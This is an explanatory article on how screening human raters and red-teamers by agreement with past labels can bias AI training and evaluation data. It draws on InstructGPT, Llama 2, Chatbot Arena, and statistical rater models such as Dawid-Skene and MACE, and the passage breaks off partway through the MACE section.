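# Selection bias when human raters and red-teamers are chosen by agreement with past labels or with the model

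## How are human raters chosen, and where does agreement come in?

Human raters label, score or compare items so that developers can train or evaluate an AI system. A rater may mark whether a comment is offensive, score a chatbot's answer from 1 to 7, or pick the better of two answers to the same question. Red-teamers look for inputs or situations in which a model behaves badly, and developers use their findings in training and in safety evaluations. Raters may be contractors, crowdworkers, volunteers, domain experts or a developer's own staff.

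Much of this work produces preference data, meaning human judgments of which of two or more model responses is better. Developers use preference data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for making a language model behave as people want. One of the best documented cases is InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built at OpenAI in three steps. First, raters wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them. Second, raters ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on every pair in each ranking. A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y), which predicts how much people would like the response. Training minimises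 the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where y₁ is the response that the rater preferred, y₂ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The difference between two rewards is then the log odds that a person would prefer the first response; a difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%. In the third step the researchers trained the language model to produce responses with a high reward. From that point the reward model stands in for the raters, including on prompts that no rater has seen.

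The roughly 40 contractors who supplied this training data also did the main evaluations of the finished model, so the choice of contractors affected both what InstructGPT learned and the ratings it received.

Selection bias arises when the people in a sample differ from those left out in a way related to what is being measured. Suppose a developer gives candidates a 20-item test and admits those who match the reference labels (the existing answers) at least 75% of the time. On 14 items, every attentive person gives the same answer as the label. The other six are jokes about religion that the developer has labeled harmless but 30% of attentive people find offensive. A candidate who clicks at random matches about ten labels and fails. An attentive candidate who finds the jokes offensive matches 14 labels, or 70%, and also fails. If the developer later asks the admitted raters about similar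 jokes, they will all call them harmless, although 30% of attentive people find such jokes offensive. If only four of the 20 items had been such jokes, the candidate who found them offensive would have scored 80% and passed.

Agreement screening is the general name for this practice: admitting, keeping, weighting or removing raters by how often they match reference labels.

### How agreement is measured

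The simplest measure is the share of items on which the rater and the reference coincide. Its weakness is that two parties can coincide often by luck, especially when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of matching labels and p_e is the share one would expect if both parties handed out their labels independently, each at its usual rate. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Take a rater who judges 100 chatbot responses that a developer has already labelled:

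| | Developer: harmful | Developer: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater: harmful | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rater: harmless | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two match on 80 items, so p_o = 0.80. By chance they would both choose "harmful" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of items and both choose "harmless" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so p_e = 0.68. Kappa is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. A second rater who marks every response as harmless without reading any would also match the developer on 80 items, but p_e would then be 0.80 too, and kappa would be 0. A cutoff of 75% raw agreement would admit both raters.

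A cutoff stated in kappa is usually more demanding than it looks. With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.65 requires 82.5% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.75 requires 87.5%. With the table's 20/80 split, the same cutoffs require about 89% and 92%. When a label is very rare, kappa becomes erratic. If each party marks two responses in 100 as harmful and only one of those responses is the same, they agree on 98% of items but kappa is only 0.49. A competent rater can therefore fail over a couple of responses.

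Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, ran into this problem when they coded how papers in natural language processing (NLP) describe their raters. For several categories, the coders often agreed, but their scores were moderate or poor on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters. Alpha was negative for one category, the raters' nation of origin. Kunilovskaya and colleagues attributed this to the fact that hardly any papers mentioned it, not to real disagreement.

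Kappa is also symmetric, so its value is the same whether the rater or the developer was wrong on the 20 items in the table where they differ.

### When developers select raters, and what the raters must match

Selection can happen at three points. Before the work starts, a developer can give raters an admission test. During the work, the developer can mix in gold questions, which have a known reference label, and drop raters who miss too many. Afterward, it can delete or down-weight the judgments of raters who look unreliable.

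The stage at which raters are screened for agreement affects what outsiders can check later. People who fail an admission test contribute no judgments, so nobody can reconstruct how the dataset would have looked with them in it. If raters are removed afterwards, their judgments stay on file, and another analyst can put them back and compare. Raters who are monitored during the work may learn which answers keep them employed. Community Notes, which lets volunteers attach corrections to posts on X, creates a similar incentive because people earn the right to write notes by rating other notes in line with the eventual outcome.

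The reference that candidates' labels are compared with can come from three places. The developer's staff may label the test items themselves, so candidates have to match the judgment of a few people. The reference may instead come from other raters, as a majority vote or the distribution of past votes. For its HelpSteer family of preference datasets, Nvidia kept the ratings for each item that were closest together. Or the reference may be a model's output, which calls for the most care when the raters will go on to judge models.

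### The admission tests for InstructGPT and Llama 2

Ouyang and colleagues recruited candidate raters through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, then chose among them using four criteria, two of which measured agreement with the researchers. For one, candidates flagged sensitive content in a set of prompts and responses that the researchers had also labelled. "Sensitive" covered anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political text. For the other, candidates ranked several model responses by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. Both criteria had a soft cutoff of 75% agreement.

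The other two criteria did not involve matching labels. Candidates wrote responses to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, with a soft cutoff at 6. They also listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers wanted a team that could do this across many groups, but they could not legally hire on demographic grounds, so they asked about ability. Because these answers were subjective, the researchers made the final choice by judgment rather than applying the cutoffs mechanically. A candidate who fell just short on agreement could therefore still be chosen for knowledge that the team lacked, though it is unknown how often this happened.

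Percentages can make the reference in such a test look more fixed than it is. Ouyang and colleagues revised their labelling instructions during the project, partly because they came to understand better what they wanted to measure. They also had raters put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Someone who disagreed with the researchers' early rankings because a helpful answer was also risky would have been closer to the later standard.

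Meta's screening of raters for Llama 2, an openly released model family, was stricter. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, required candidates to agree with the developers' criteria on 80% of the answers in a test that included sensitive topics. In another test, candidates graded responses and ranked alternatives, and had to match the team's preferences on at least 27 of 31 questions (87%). Further tests covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing.

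*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what leading developers have published about their alignment work, notes that Meta described these tests in connection with raters who write example answers, and that it is unclear whether they also applied to the raters who supplied Llama 2's preference data. Raters who write example answers have to apply a house style and a policy, so checking whether they can do so is reasonable quality control. But preference raters are there to report which response is better, and a test that requires them to share the team's preferences partly fixes the answer in advance.

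Not all early projects screened raters by agreement. Chalkidis quotes Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, which reports that the team did not filter workers by agreement or by other direct measures of label quality. The team recruited mainly US-based workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork marketplace, and picked those who produced the most. This was still a form of selection, but by output instead of agreement. The team left the concepts of helpfulness and harmlessness largely to the workers' own interpretation, hoping for more diverse data. It also discarded comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest available preference, which removed close calls from the dataset but not the raters who made them.

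### What the unscreened raters of InstructGPT preferred

One comparison in the InstructGPT paper bears directly on whether screening matters. To see whether the model would please people other than its own trainers, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors, the "held-out labelers", who produced no training data and took no screening test.

The unscreened raters ranked the models much as the screened raters did, and they preferred all InstructGPT models to the GPT-3 baselines by a wide margin. They also agreed with one another more often, 77.3% of the time (plus or minus 1.3 points) compared with 72.6% (plus or minus 1.5) for the screened raters. Both rates were comparable to the 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier project on summaries.

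The unscreened group liked the resulting model no less than the screened group did, which is evidence against a strong version of the worry about screening, that it admits only people with peculiar tastes. Screening also did not visibly produce more consistent raters. Agreement was almost five points higher in the unscreened group, but this does not show that screening lowered agreement, because the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random. The unscreened group may, for example, have had easier items or been more homogeneous.

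The comparison is also poorly suited to detecting lost dissent. The screened raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. Two groups can agree on a difference that large and still disagree sharply about political jokes or medical warnings, because a win rate averages over all prompts and only a small share of them are contested. Both groups also came from the same labour market. A better test would have candidates who failed the screening judge the same responses as those who passed, with separate results for contested items. Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree about the right behaviour.

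The paper also reports a check in which the researchers divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested the predictions on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for raters the models had not learned from and 72.4% for those they had. The difference is small, so the models had not merely memorised individual tastes. But all five groups came from the same team, so any traits the raters shared were present in both the training and test groups. The check is therefore weaker evidence about screening than it may appear.

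### Flagging unusual voters on open platforms

Public evaluation sites have no admission test, and their operators screen users afterwards. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) proposed a statistical test for anomalous users that compares each person's votes with past votes on the same pairs of models.

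The test works in two stages. Code a vote as 1 if the user prefers the second model of the pair and 0 if the user prefers the first. For the user's i-th vote, with N past votes on record for that pair, compute

p_i = (1 + number of past votes at least as large as this one) / (N + 1).

If 9 of 99 past voters preferred the second model and the new user does too, p_i is (1 + 9)/100 = 0.10. If the new user prefers the first model, all 99 past votes count and p_i is 1. A small p_i means that few others have cast the same vote. With votes coded this way, the test is one-sided because a vote for the first model, coded 0, adds no evidence against a user, however rare it is.

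The second stage adds up the evidence over j votes with a method of the statistician Ronald Fisher:

M_j = −2 (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_j).

If the user's votes are exchangeable with the historical ones, which roughly means that they could have come from the same crowd, M_j should rarely exceed a threshold from the chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom. Chiang and colleagues check this at five randomly chosen points within a user's first 100 votes, so that users can't time their behaviour around the checks, and divide the permitted error rate α by five to account for the repeated checks. At α = 0.1, the threshold after ten votes is about 35. A user who has sided ten times with a 10% minority has an M_j of 46, which exceeds the threshold, while siding ten times with a 21% minority gives 31, which is below it.

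M_j measures how rare a set of votes is, whatever the reason. A script that always picks the second answer can get the same value as a specialist who keeps noticing an error that most users miss.

Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 50 users. They picked 25 anomalous ones by hand, people who had typed "hi" a hundred times or entered garbled text, and 25 normal ones at random from users with at least 50 votes, whose prompts they inspected. At α = 0.1 the test flagged 14 users: 13 of the anomalous ones, about half, and one of the normal ones. The 90% true positive rate given in the paper refers to the share of flagged users who were anomalous. The researchers attribute the misses to anomalous users behaving abnormally only some of the time. The trial gives little information about dissenters, since neither group consisted of people with considered but unusual preferences.

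Ebert (2025), in *3D Arena*, describes a similar filter on a site where people vote on computer-generated 3D objects. A binomial test compares each user's voting pattern with the community consensus and flags those whose deviation would have a probability below 0.00001. It flagged 31 of 8,096 users, or 0.4%. Ebert calls this fraud detection, and the threshold is strict enough that few ordinary dissenters risk being flagged. The median user cast only eight votes. If one expects a user to side with the consensus 70% of the time, eight straight votes against it have a probability of about 0.00007, which is still above the threshold. The users the test can flag are those who vote a lot and deviate persistently, which could include professionals with firm standards as well as manipulators. Ebert finds that voters reward bright, textured objects, while professional workflows depend on clean underlying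 geometry, so professionals could disagree with the consensus on this site.

### Why developers screen

One reason to screen raters is that some ratings are plainly wrong. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students relabel a random sample of comparisons, checking factual claims with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each comparison. Two such experts agreed with each other on 79% to 90% of comparisons, and ordinary users agreed with the experts on 73% to 83%. The researchers attribute most of the gap between these two rates to users' slips and overlooked factual errors. They attribute the remaining disagreement between experts mostly to questions without a single right answer, where one can argue for either response.

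Such errors matter even when they favor neither model, because random votes pull every result towards 50%. A leaderboard with many careless voters therefore understates the difference between good and bad models. In the same sample, users preferred GPT-4-Turbo to a much weaker Llama 2 model 81% of the time, while the two experts did so 89% and 87% of the time. Coin flips in 18% of the users' votes would produce about the same gap, although users and experts may also have valued different things.

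The problem is more serious in training data. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons to save money, so other raters could not outvote a careless one. Screening raters in advance is then cheaper than checking every label. The researchers wanted raters who could recognise harmful content and respond to it with care, a skill that varies among candidates. They also kept the team of raters small so that they could talk with them at length and answer questions about difficult cases, which made each hiring decision matter more.

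Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that collecting several labels per comparison, instead of one, would have helped them find the areas where their contractors disagree. They state that the model follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, and they do not claim that this group is the right source of preferences.

### How much developers disclose

Outsiders can seldom tell which selection rule was used for a dataset or an evaluation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined 2,667 rating tasks in 1,603 papers from the main NLP venues between 2018 and 2025. The papers gave the recruitment strategy for 90.4% of tasks and the raters' level of expertise for 86.5%, but they reported on training for only 18.7% and released usable guidelines for 34.1%. If a paper reports that raters had to reach a given agreement score but does not include the guidelines, readers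 cannot tell what the raters had to agree with.

Studies that use human judgment to evaluate models failed to report recruitment, pay, training and quality control, which includes filtering after the fact, more often than studies that build datasets. Reporting improved up to 2021 and more slowly after 2022, the year the field introduced a checklist for responsible research.

These percentages come with some caveats. The researchers extracted the information with a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they chose from six candidates because it agreed best with a reference set that people had compiled from 41 papers. That choice is itself a small case of agreement screening. The model's agreement with the set was 79.9%, about the same as between two human coders. The researchers found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "annotator" and "crowdsourcing", which probably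 favours authors who take the subject seriously. They also warn that a team may have used a practice that its paper doesn't report. For the same reason, the literature cannot give a firm figure for how common agreement screening is.

Commercial developers publish less about how they choose raters, and less than they once did. Chalkidis searched the public documents of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) for answers to ten questions. Nearly everything he found about selecting raters came from three early sources, the papers on InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2. He found nothing further on how the companies hire and select raters for GPT-4 and its successors up to GPT-5, or for Llama 3 and 4. The Gemini reports mention diversity of age, gender and ethnicity for some data collection but no screening, and the Gemma and Qwen documents don't mention rater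 selection. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 state that outside data work platforms engage and manage the workers, but not who sets the admission test or whose labels serve as the reference.

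## When does agreement with past labels measure a rater's skill?

Agreement with reference labels measures a rater's skill well when most of the labels are right and the rater's mistakes are unrelated to the labels' mistakes. When the rater and the labels tend to be wrong about the same items, their shared mistakes count as agreement, so a less accurate rater can score higher than a more accurate one.

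### The agreement formula

Suppose every item has a correct answer. A rater gives that answer on a share a of the items, and the reference label is correct on a share r. Let the shared-error rate w be the share of items on which both are wrong. If each item has only two possible answers, the rater and the reference label give the same answer whenever both are wrong, so they agree on the items both get right and the items both get wrong.

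At least one of the two is wrong on (1 − a) + (1 − r) − w of the items. Without the subtraction, shared errors would count twice. Both are right on the rest, which comes to a + r − 1 + w. Adding the shared errors gives

agreement = a + r − 1 + 2w.

If the rater's errors are independent of the reference's errors, w is the product of the two error rates, (1 − a)(1 − r), and the formula becomes

agreement = (1 − r) + (2r − 1)a.

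Agreement then rises with accuracy as long as r is above one half. With r = 0.85, a rater who guesses will match the reference 50% of the time, one who is 80% accurate will match it 71% of the time, and a perfect rater will match it 85% of the time. The agreement scores are closer together than the true accuracies, but in the same order. A developer who knows r can calculate a rater's accuracy from their agreement.

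At r = 0.5, all raters match half the labels on average, whatever their skill, and below that, more skilled raters match fewer. This can happen in part of a dataset even if the labels are good overall. Labels that are right on 85% of all comments might be right on only 40% of the sarcastic ones. On a test of only sarcastic comments, a perfect rater would then match 40% of the labels, while someone guessing at random would match about 50%.

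When items have more than two possible answers, agreement can rank raters correctly even with less accurate past labels, because two independent mistakes are less likely to match. With four options and mistakes spread evenly across the wrong ones, agreement ranks raters correctly whenever r, the accuracy of the past labels, is above one quarter.

### What shared errors do to the ranking

Now take a reference with r = 0.85 and three raters. Rater A is right on 90% of items and makes independent errors, so w = 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015. Rater B is right on only 85% but shares many of the reference's mistakes, with w = 0.10. The last rater is always right. Over 1,000 items, the counts are as follows:

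| | Rater A | Rater B | Perfect rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 765 | 800 | 850 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 100 | 0 |
| Only the rater wrong | 85 | 50 | 0 |
| Only the reference wrong | 135 | 50 | 150 |
| Agreement | 78% | 90% | 85% |

A cutoff of 80% rejects A and keeps B, and raising it to 90% also rejects the perfect rater but still keeps B. Cohen's kappa doesn't help here. If "yes" and "no" are equally common in all the labels, it ranks the three raters in the same order, with 0.56 for A, 0.70 for the perfect rater and 0.80 for B.

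B could overtake A with far fewer shared errors. Each shared error counts twice in the formula, so a shared-error rate 2.5 points higher offsets a five-point lead in accuracy. B would match A at w = 0.04, or 40 shared errors in 1,000 items, compared with about 22 if B's errors were independent.

This can happen when B learned the task from examples that contain the reference's mistakes, or has the same gap in knowledge as the people who wrote the labels. For example, two people who don't know a slang term will both miss the insult in it.

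The formula also implies that a rater can score above r only if the reference shares more than half of the rater's errors. If a developer believes that its labels are about 85% right and a candidate matches 95% of them over a long test, the candidate has probably learned to repeat some of the reference's errors. A developer that assumes its labels are error-free will take the same score as evidence of excellent skill.

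One response is to have someone recheck the items on which a rater and the reference differ. In the table, A differs from the reference on 220 items and is right on 135 of them, so reviewing A's disagreements would uncover 135 of the reference's 150 errors. Reviewing B's would uncover only 50, which makes A more useful for correcting the labels despite having the lower score. Neither review can find errors that the rater shares with the reference, because these look like correct matches. The developer would therefore also have to recheck a sample of the items on which everyone agrees.

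### How a short test changes the pool

The percentages above are long-run averages, and admission tests are short. Take a test of 31 items on which candidates need at least 27 matches, a cutoff borrowed from one of Meta's tests for Llama 2. If a candidate matches each label with probability p, independently from item to item, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(31, k) pᵏ (1 − p)³¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 27 to 31,

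where C(31, k) is the number of ways to choose which k items match. For p = 0.95 the chance is 0.98, and for p = 0.85 it is 0.49. A difference of ten points in matching becomes a difference of 49 points in admission, because the cutoff of 87% falls between the two rates.

Suppose 70% of applicants match past labels 95% of the time and 30% match them 85% of the time. Out of 1,000 applicants, about 687 from the larger group and 148 from the smaller group pass the test. The smaller group's share falls from 30% to about 18%, and a second, similar test would bring it down to about 10%. If the developer takes a majority vote of three randomly chosen raters, at least two of the three will come from the smaller group on about 8% of items after one test, compared with 22% in the original pool.

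This calculation doesn't depend on why the smaller group matches less often. Its members could be less careful, in which case the test works as intended. They could also be perfect raters who match 85% of the time because only 85% of the reference labels are right. With the figures from the previous example, rater A would pass this test 16% of the time, the perfect rater 49% and rater B 81%.

These numbers are illustrative, and their least realistic assumption is that items are independent. People who differ from the reference for a reason, like the candidate who found the religious jokes offensive, tend to differ on the same items. If a group matches every label except those on one type of item, all its members will pass a 31-item test with four such items and fail one with five. Members who retake the same test will get the same result.

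### Inferring skill without an answer key

Often there is no answer key, only labels from several raters on the same items. Statistical methods can still estimate each rater's accuracy from the pattern of agreement alone. These methods provide the best theoretical reason to treat agreement as evidence of skill.

Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed one for anthropologists, who ask informants about a culture without knowing the answers themselves. Their theory is known as cultural consensus theory. It gives each informant i a competence Dᵢ, the probability that the informant knows the answer to a question. An informant who doesn't know picks one of the L possible answers at random. Two informants then match if both know the answer, or if at least one of them is guessing and the answers happen to coincide. This gives

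P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L.

After a correction for guessing, the share of matching answers between two informants estimates the product DᵢDⱼ. One pair isn't enough to tell which informant knows more, but three informants form three pairs, which is enough to solve for all three values of D.

Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true/false questions of general knowledge. Among three of the students, the first matched the second on 27 questions and the third on 25, and the second and third matched on 34. Corrected for guessing, the products of each pair's competences are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70. The second student's competence is then √(0.35 × 0.70 / 0.25), or 0.99, and the same calculation gives 0.35 for the first and 0.71 for the third. According to the answer key, the true figures were 0.35, 0.80 and 0.80. The method identified the weak student without using the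 answer key, although the estimates are rough with only 40 questions and three people.

With all 41 students, the estimates were much better, and their correlation with the students' actual scores was 0.93. The researchers then inferred the correct answers, giving more weight to competent students, and got 39 of the 40 right. With only four students, two strong and two weak, they got 37 right, and all three mistakes were on questions where the students split two against two.

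The only error in the full group was on the false statement that the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton, which most of the students marked as true. No weighting scheme can correct this kind of error, because the students who answered correctly appeared to be wrong. The inferred probabilities were also so close to 0 or 1 across the test that they were little help in spotting a mistake. Romney and colleagues acknowledge that one can never fully guard against such errors.

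*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses a similar problem in medicine, where observers make errors in patient records and nobody knows the true values. Its model, now widely used for crowdsourced labels, estimates how often each rater answers k when the truth is c. It can therefore distinguish a rater who flags too many harmless comments from one who misses harmful ones, and correct for either habit instead of discarding the rater.

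The program alternates between two steps, which the data-labelling company Toloka describes in its *DawidSkene* documentation. First, it uses the raters' answers and their current estimated error rates to estimate the probability of each possible true label for every item. Then it uses those probabilities to re-estimate each rater's error rates. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Raters who often agree with the most probable label gain more influence over later estimates of the true labels.

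### The assumptions behind these methods

Romney and colleagues state three assumptions behind cultural consensus theory. One answer key must apply to all informants. Informants must respond independently given the correct answer, so that their answers resemble one another only because they resemble the truth. Each informant's competence must be the same across questions, though the researchers found that the method tolerates some departure from this. The standard Dawid-Skene model also assumes a single true label and independent errors, but it allows accuracy to vary with that label.

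Independence is the assumption most likely to fail when raters share a background or a training manual. Suppose three people label yes/no items. Rater X is always right. Raters Y and Z are wrong on the same 20% of items, so they always agree with each other and each agrees with X 80% of the time. Cultural consensus theory fits these three agreement rates perfectly, but it estimates an accuracy of 100% for Y and Z and 80% for X, when the true values are 80% for Y and Z and 100% for X. The Dawid-Skene procedure also fits the data perfectly and gives the same wrong estimates if it starts from the majority vote, as implementations commonly do, because Y and Z are the majority on every item.

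Romney and colleagues offer a way to check whether informants' answers draw on one body of knowledge. If they do, a single factor should account for most of the pattern of matches, and every informant should be positively related to it. In the general knowledge test, the first factor was about five times as large as the next. If a second large factor appears, the informants may come from two cultures, and the researcher should not use the model to rank them.

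This check can detect a split between two large groups of raters. It is of little use against an error that nearly everyone makes, because the resulting agreement looks like shared knowledge. It also covers only the people still in the data, so a developer who has already screened candidates for agreement will tend to find one dominant factor, partly because the screening removed the people who would have formed another.

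The original setting also differs from AI labelling in purpose, because Romney and colleagues wanted to know what a culture holds to be true. They discuss fieldwork in the Peruvian Amazon, where the anthropologist Boster walked Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. The informants who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again, which suggests that they knew the plants and were not guessing. Aguaruna usage determines what a plant is called in Aguaruna, so a majority of informants can hardly be wrong about it, whereas a majority of raters can easily be wrong about a drug's side effects. By its own terms, the theory does not cover personal preferences.

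### When people agree on poor answers

The psychologists Weiss and Shanteau have criticised the use of consensus as a sign of expertise on the simple ground that people may agree on poor answers. They proposed an index, called CWS, that requires neither an answer key nor other people's opinions. It starts from two things that any expert must be able to do, which are to respond differently to different cases and to respond similarly to the same case when it comes up again:

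CWS = discrimination / inconsistency.

When answers are numerical, discrimination is how much a rater's scores vary across different items, and inconsistency is how much they vary when the same item is repeated. A rater who gives every item the same score shows no discrimination, while one who clicks at random is inconsistent. A rater who disagrees with the past labels but has firm and sensible standards can do well on both measures.

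In *Criteria for performance evaluation*, Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) compared the CWS index with consensus on two tasks with indisputable right answers. Twenty students added and multiplied numbers in their heads under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine positions. The researchers ranked the participants by average error, by CWS and by distance from the group's average response, then measured how well the rankings matched, with 1 meaning the same order.

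CWS matched the accuracy ranking moderately well, at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for putting, but consensus matched it better, at 0.70 and 0.89. This counts against the criticism, because people who were close to the group tended to be more accurate. A developer choosing between the two measures for these tasks should have chosen consensus.

Both tasks suit consensus, however, because everyone was aiming at the same target and individual errors in different directions largely cancelled out in the average. Weiss and colleagues use arithmetic to show how consensus could fail. If everyone estimated 46 × 57 by rounding to the nearest ten, the group would settle on 50 × 60, or 3,000, and someone who worked out the correct answer of 2,622 would look like an outlier. The researchers conclude that consensus can stand in for correct answers when people do the task reasonably well, which is much the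 same condition as r above one half with uncorrelated errors.

A rater can also get a high CWS score without judging quality at all. One who consistently scores answers by their length, for example, will discriminate well between items and repeat the same scores later. Weiss and Shanteau accept this and describe a high score as necessary for expertise but not sufficient. Their argument shows that agreement doesn't prove skill, not that it is useless as evidence, and their data suggest that on some tasks it is good evidence.

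### Facts, policies and opinions

The formulas above all assume that an item has a correct answer. Whether it does depends on what the developer wants the labels to record. This is commonly a fact, the application of a written policy, or the spread of opinion in a population, and agreement means something different in each case.

A factual question, such as whether a chatbot gave the right boiling point for a chemical, has an answer that doesn't depend on the rater. Here a and r can be taken literally, and screening is justified if the developer has checked the reference against something other than more raters. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) call the simplest such tasks "manifest content", such as counting how often a name occurs in a document. They treat disagreement on these tasks as noise that a developer should reduce.

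When raters apply a written policy, the policy determines which answers are correct. If a company's rules define medical advice and forbid it, a rater has to use that definition even when they would draw the line elsewhere. Matching well-chosen reference labels then shows that the rater has understood the rules. The accuracy of the reference, r, becomes the share of reference labels that follow the policy, and staff can misapply their own policy. A candidate may disagree with a label because they read the policy more closely than the person who wrote the label, so a test that asks for reasons is fairer than one that only counts matches.

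High agreement on a policy also doesn't show that the policy is good. Kraus and Kroll retell the case of a UCLA study of television violence whose designers worked hard to get their coders to agree, and succeeded. But the coding scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about a lawman, which few viewers would have done.

If the developer wants to know what a population thinks, a single item has no correct answer for a rater to match. Kraus and Kroll give the example of sorting religious content into factual and evaluative statements. Nearly everyone will call "Easter is a Christian holiday" factual, but people will differ over a sentence that expresses pity for some men and ends with a blessing, and the researchers expect the differences to follow the raters' backgrounds. Only the distribution of answers can be right or wrong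 here. If 30% of a population finds a joke offensive, a good panel reports about 30%. If screening reduces that group to 18% of the panel, as in the 31-item example, the panel will report about 18%, and hiring more raters through the same test will only make the wrong figure look more precise.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues named two approaches to subjective tasks. Prescriptive annotation asks raters to apply one set of beliefs, set out in the guidelines, instead of their own. Descriptive annotation invites raters to give their own views so that the dataset records the variety. They argue that dataset creators should explicitly choose one approach. Agreement screening suits prescriptive annotation, because a rater who departs from the guidelines has made a mistake. In descriptive annotation, it removes some of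 the variety that the developer set out to measure.

A developer can easily enforce a view while believing that it is checking facts. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, trace some of the confusion to the word "bias". In statistics, a rater whose labels are far from the group's average is biased by definition if the average counts as the truth, but in everyday use "biased" means prejudiced. A rater who belongs to the community that a comment is about may know more than the rest of the group, and then the average may reflect a prejudice that the rater's label does not.

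The boundary between the targets is also less clear than the labels suggest. Fleisig and colleagues cite work on image labelling in which raters disagreed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". They also describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which some people judged whether an outfit matched a description and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less willing to find a violation than to confirm the features that would amount to one. If a developer collected reference labels with the factual question and tested candidates with the question about rules, the candidates would appear to make mistakes even though both groups had done what was asked.

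Preference data often combines all three targets in one judgment. A rater might compare two chatbot answers about a painkiller. One gives the wrong dose, the other leaves out a warning that the developer's policy requires, and the rater may find one of them cold. A test that scores only the overall choice can't distinguish a candidate who didn't notice the wrong dose from one who dislikes the tone. If the test has separate questions about the dose, the warning and the tone, the developer can set cutoffs for the dose and the warning without screening candidates on tone.

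Descriptive tasks still need a check for raters who don't read the items. Kraus and Kroll reject keeping every answer to a subjective question, because inattention and misunderstanding occur there too. Fleisig and colleagues point to a method that checks raters only on control items so clear-cut that the researchers are willing to assume nobody could reasonably disagree. On such items r is close to 1 and there are few errors to share, so agreement comes close to measuring accuracy. The developer still has to decide which items are clear-cut, and if the people who decide all think alike, some contested items will look clear to them.

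## Who is removed when raters are filtered by agreement?

Developers who filter raters by agreement want to remove the careless ones and keep everyone else. Checking whether they succeed requires a dataset that still contains the removed raters' labels and identifies careless raters by some means other than agreement. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets for *Balancing Quality and Variation* but could use only two. Most of the others had no record of who was careless or were no longer available, and three had only one removed rater.

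### Two datasets with known careless raters

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents judgments of chatbot safety from people of different ages, genders and ethnic groups. Its DICES-350 part has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For every conversation, 123 raters in the United States each judged the last reply by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" made a rater's overall verdict on that reply "unsafe". The researchers later marked 19 raters (15%) as low quality, for example because they worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label.

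The other dataset comes from *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023), which surveyed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers about pay, privacy and rejected work to learn how they see the people who hire them. Huang and colleagues looked for careless respondents by reading their answers in the required free-text fields. For the filtering experiment, Fleisig and colleagues used 16 questions that all 207 respondents had answered on a seven-point scale, and counted 40 respondents (19%) as careless. The questions have no answer key because they ask for personal opinions and experiences.

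### How the three filters score a rater

MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, is a statistical model in the tradition of Dawid and Skene. It treats each label as the result of a hidden coin toss. With probability θ, the rater's competence, the rater gives the true answer. Otherwise the rater ignores the item and picks a label out of habit, choosing label k with probability ζ(k). The chance that a rater gives label k is therefore

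P(k) = θ · [1 if k is the true answer, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ) · ζ(k).

The program uses only the labels to estimate the true answers, the raters' competences and their habits together. A rater who clicks "safe" on everything gets a θ near 0 and a ζ(safe) near 1, provided that the program estimates a fair number of the items to be "unsafe". Fleisig and colleagues used θ as the rater's score.

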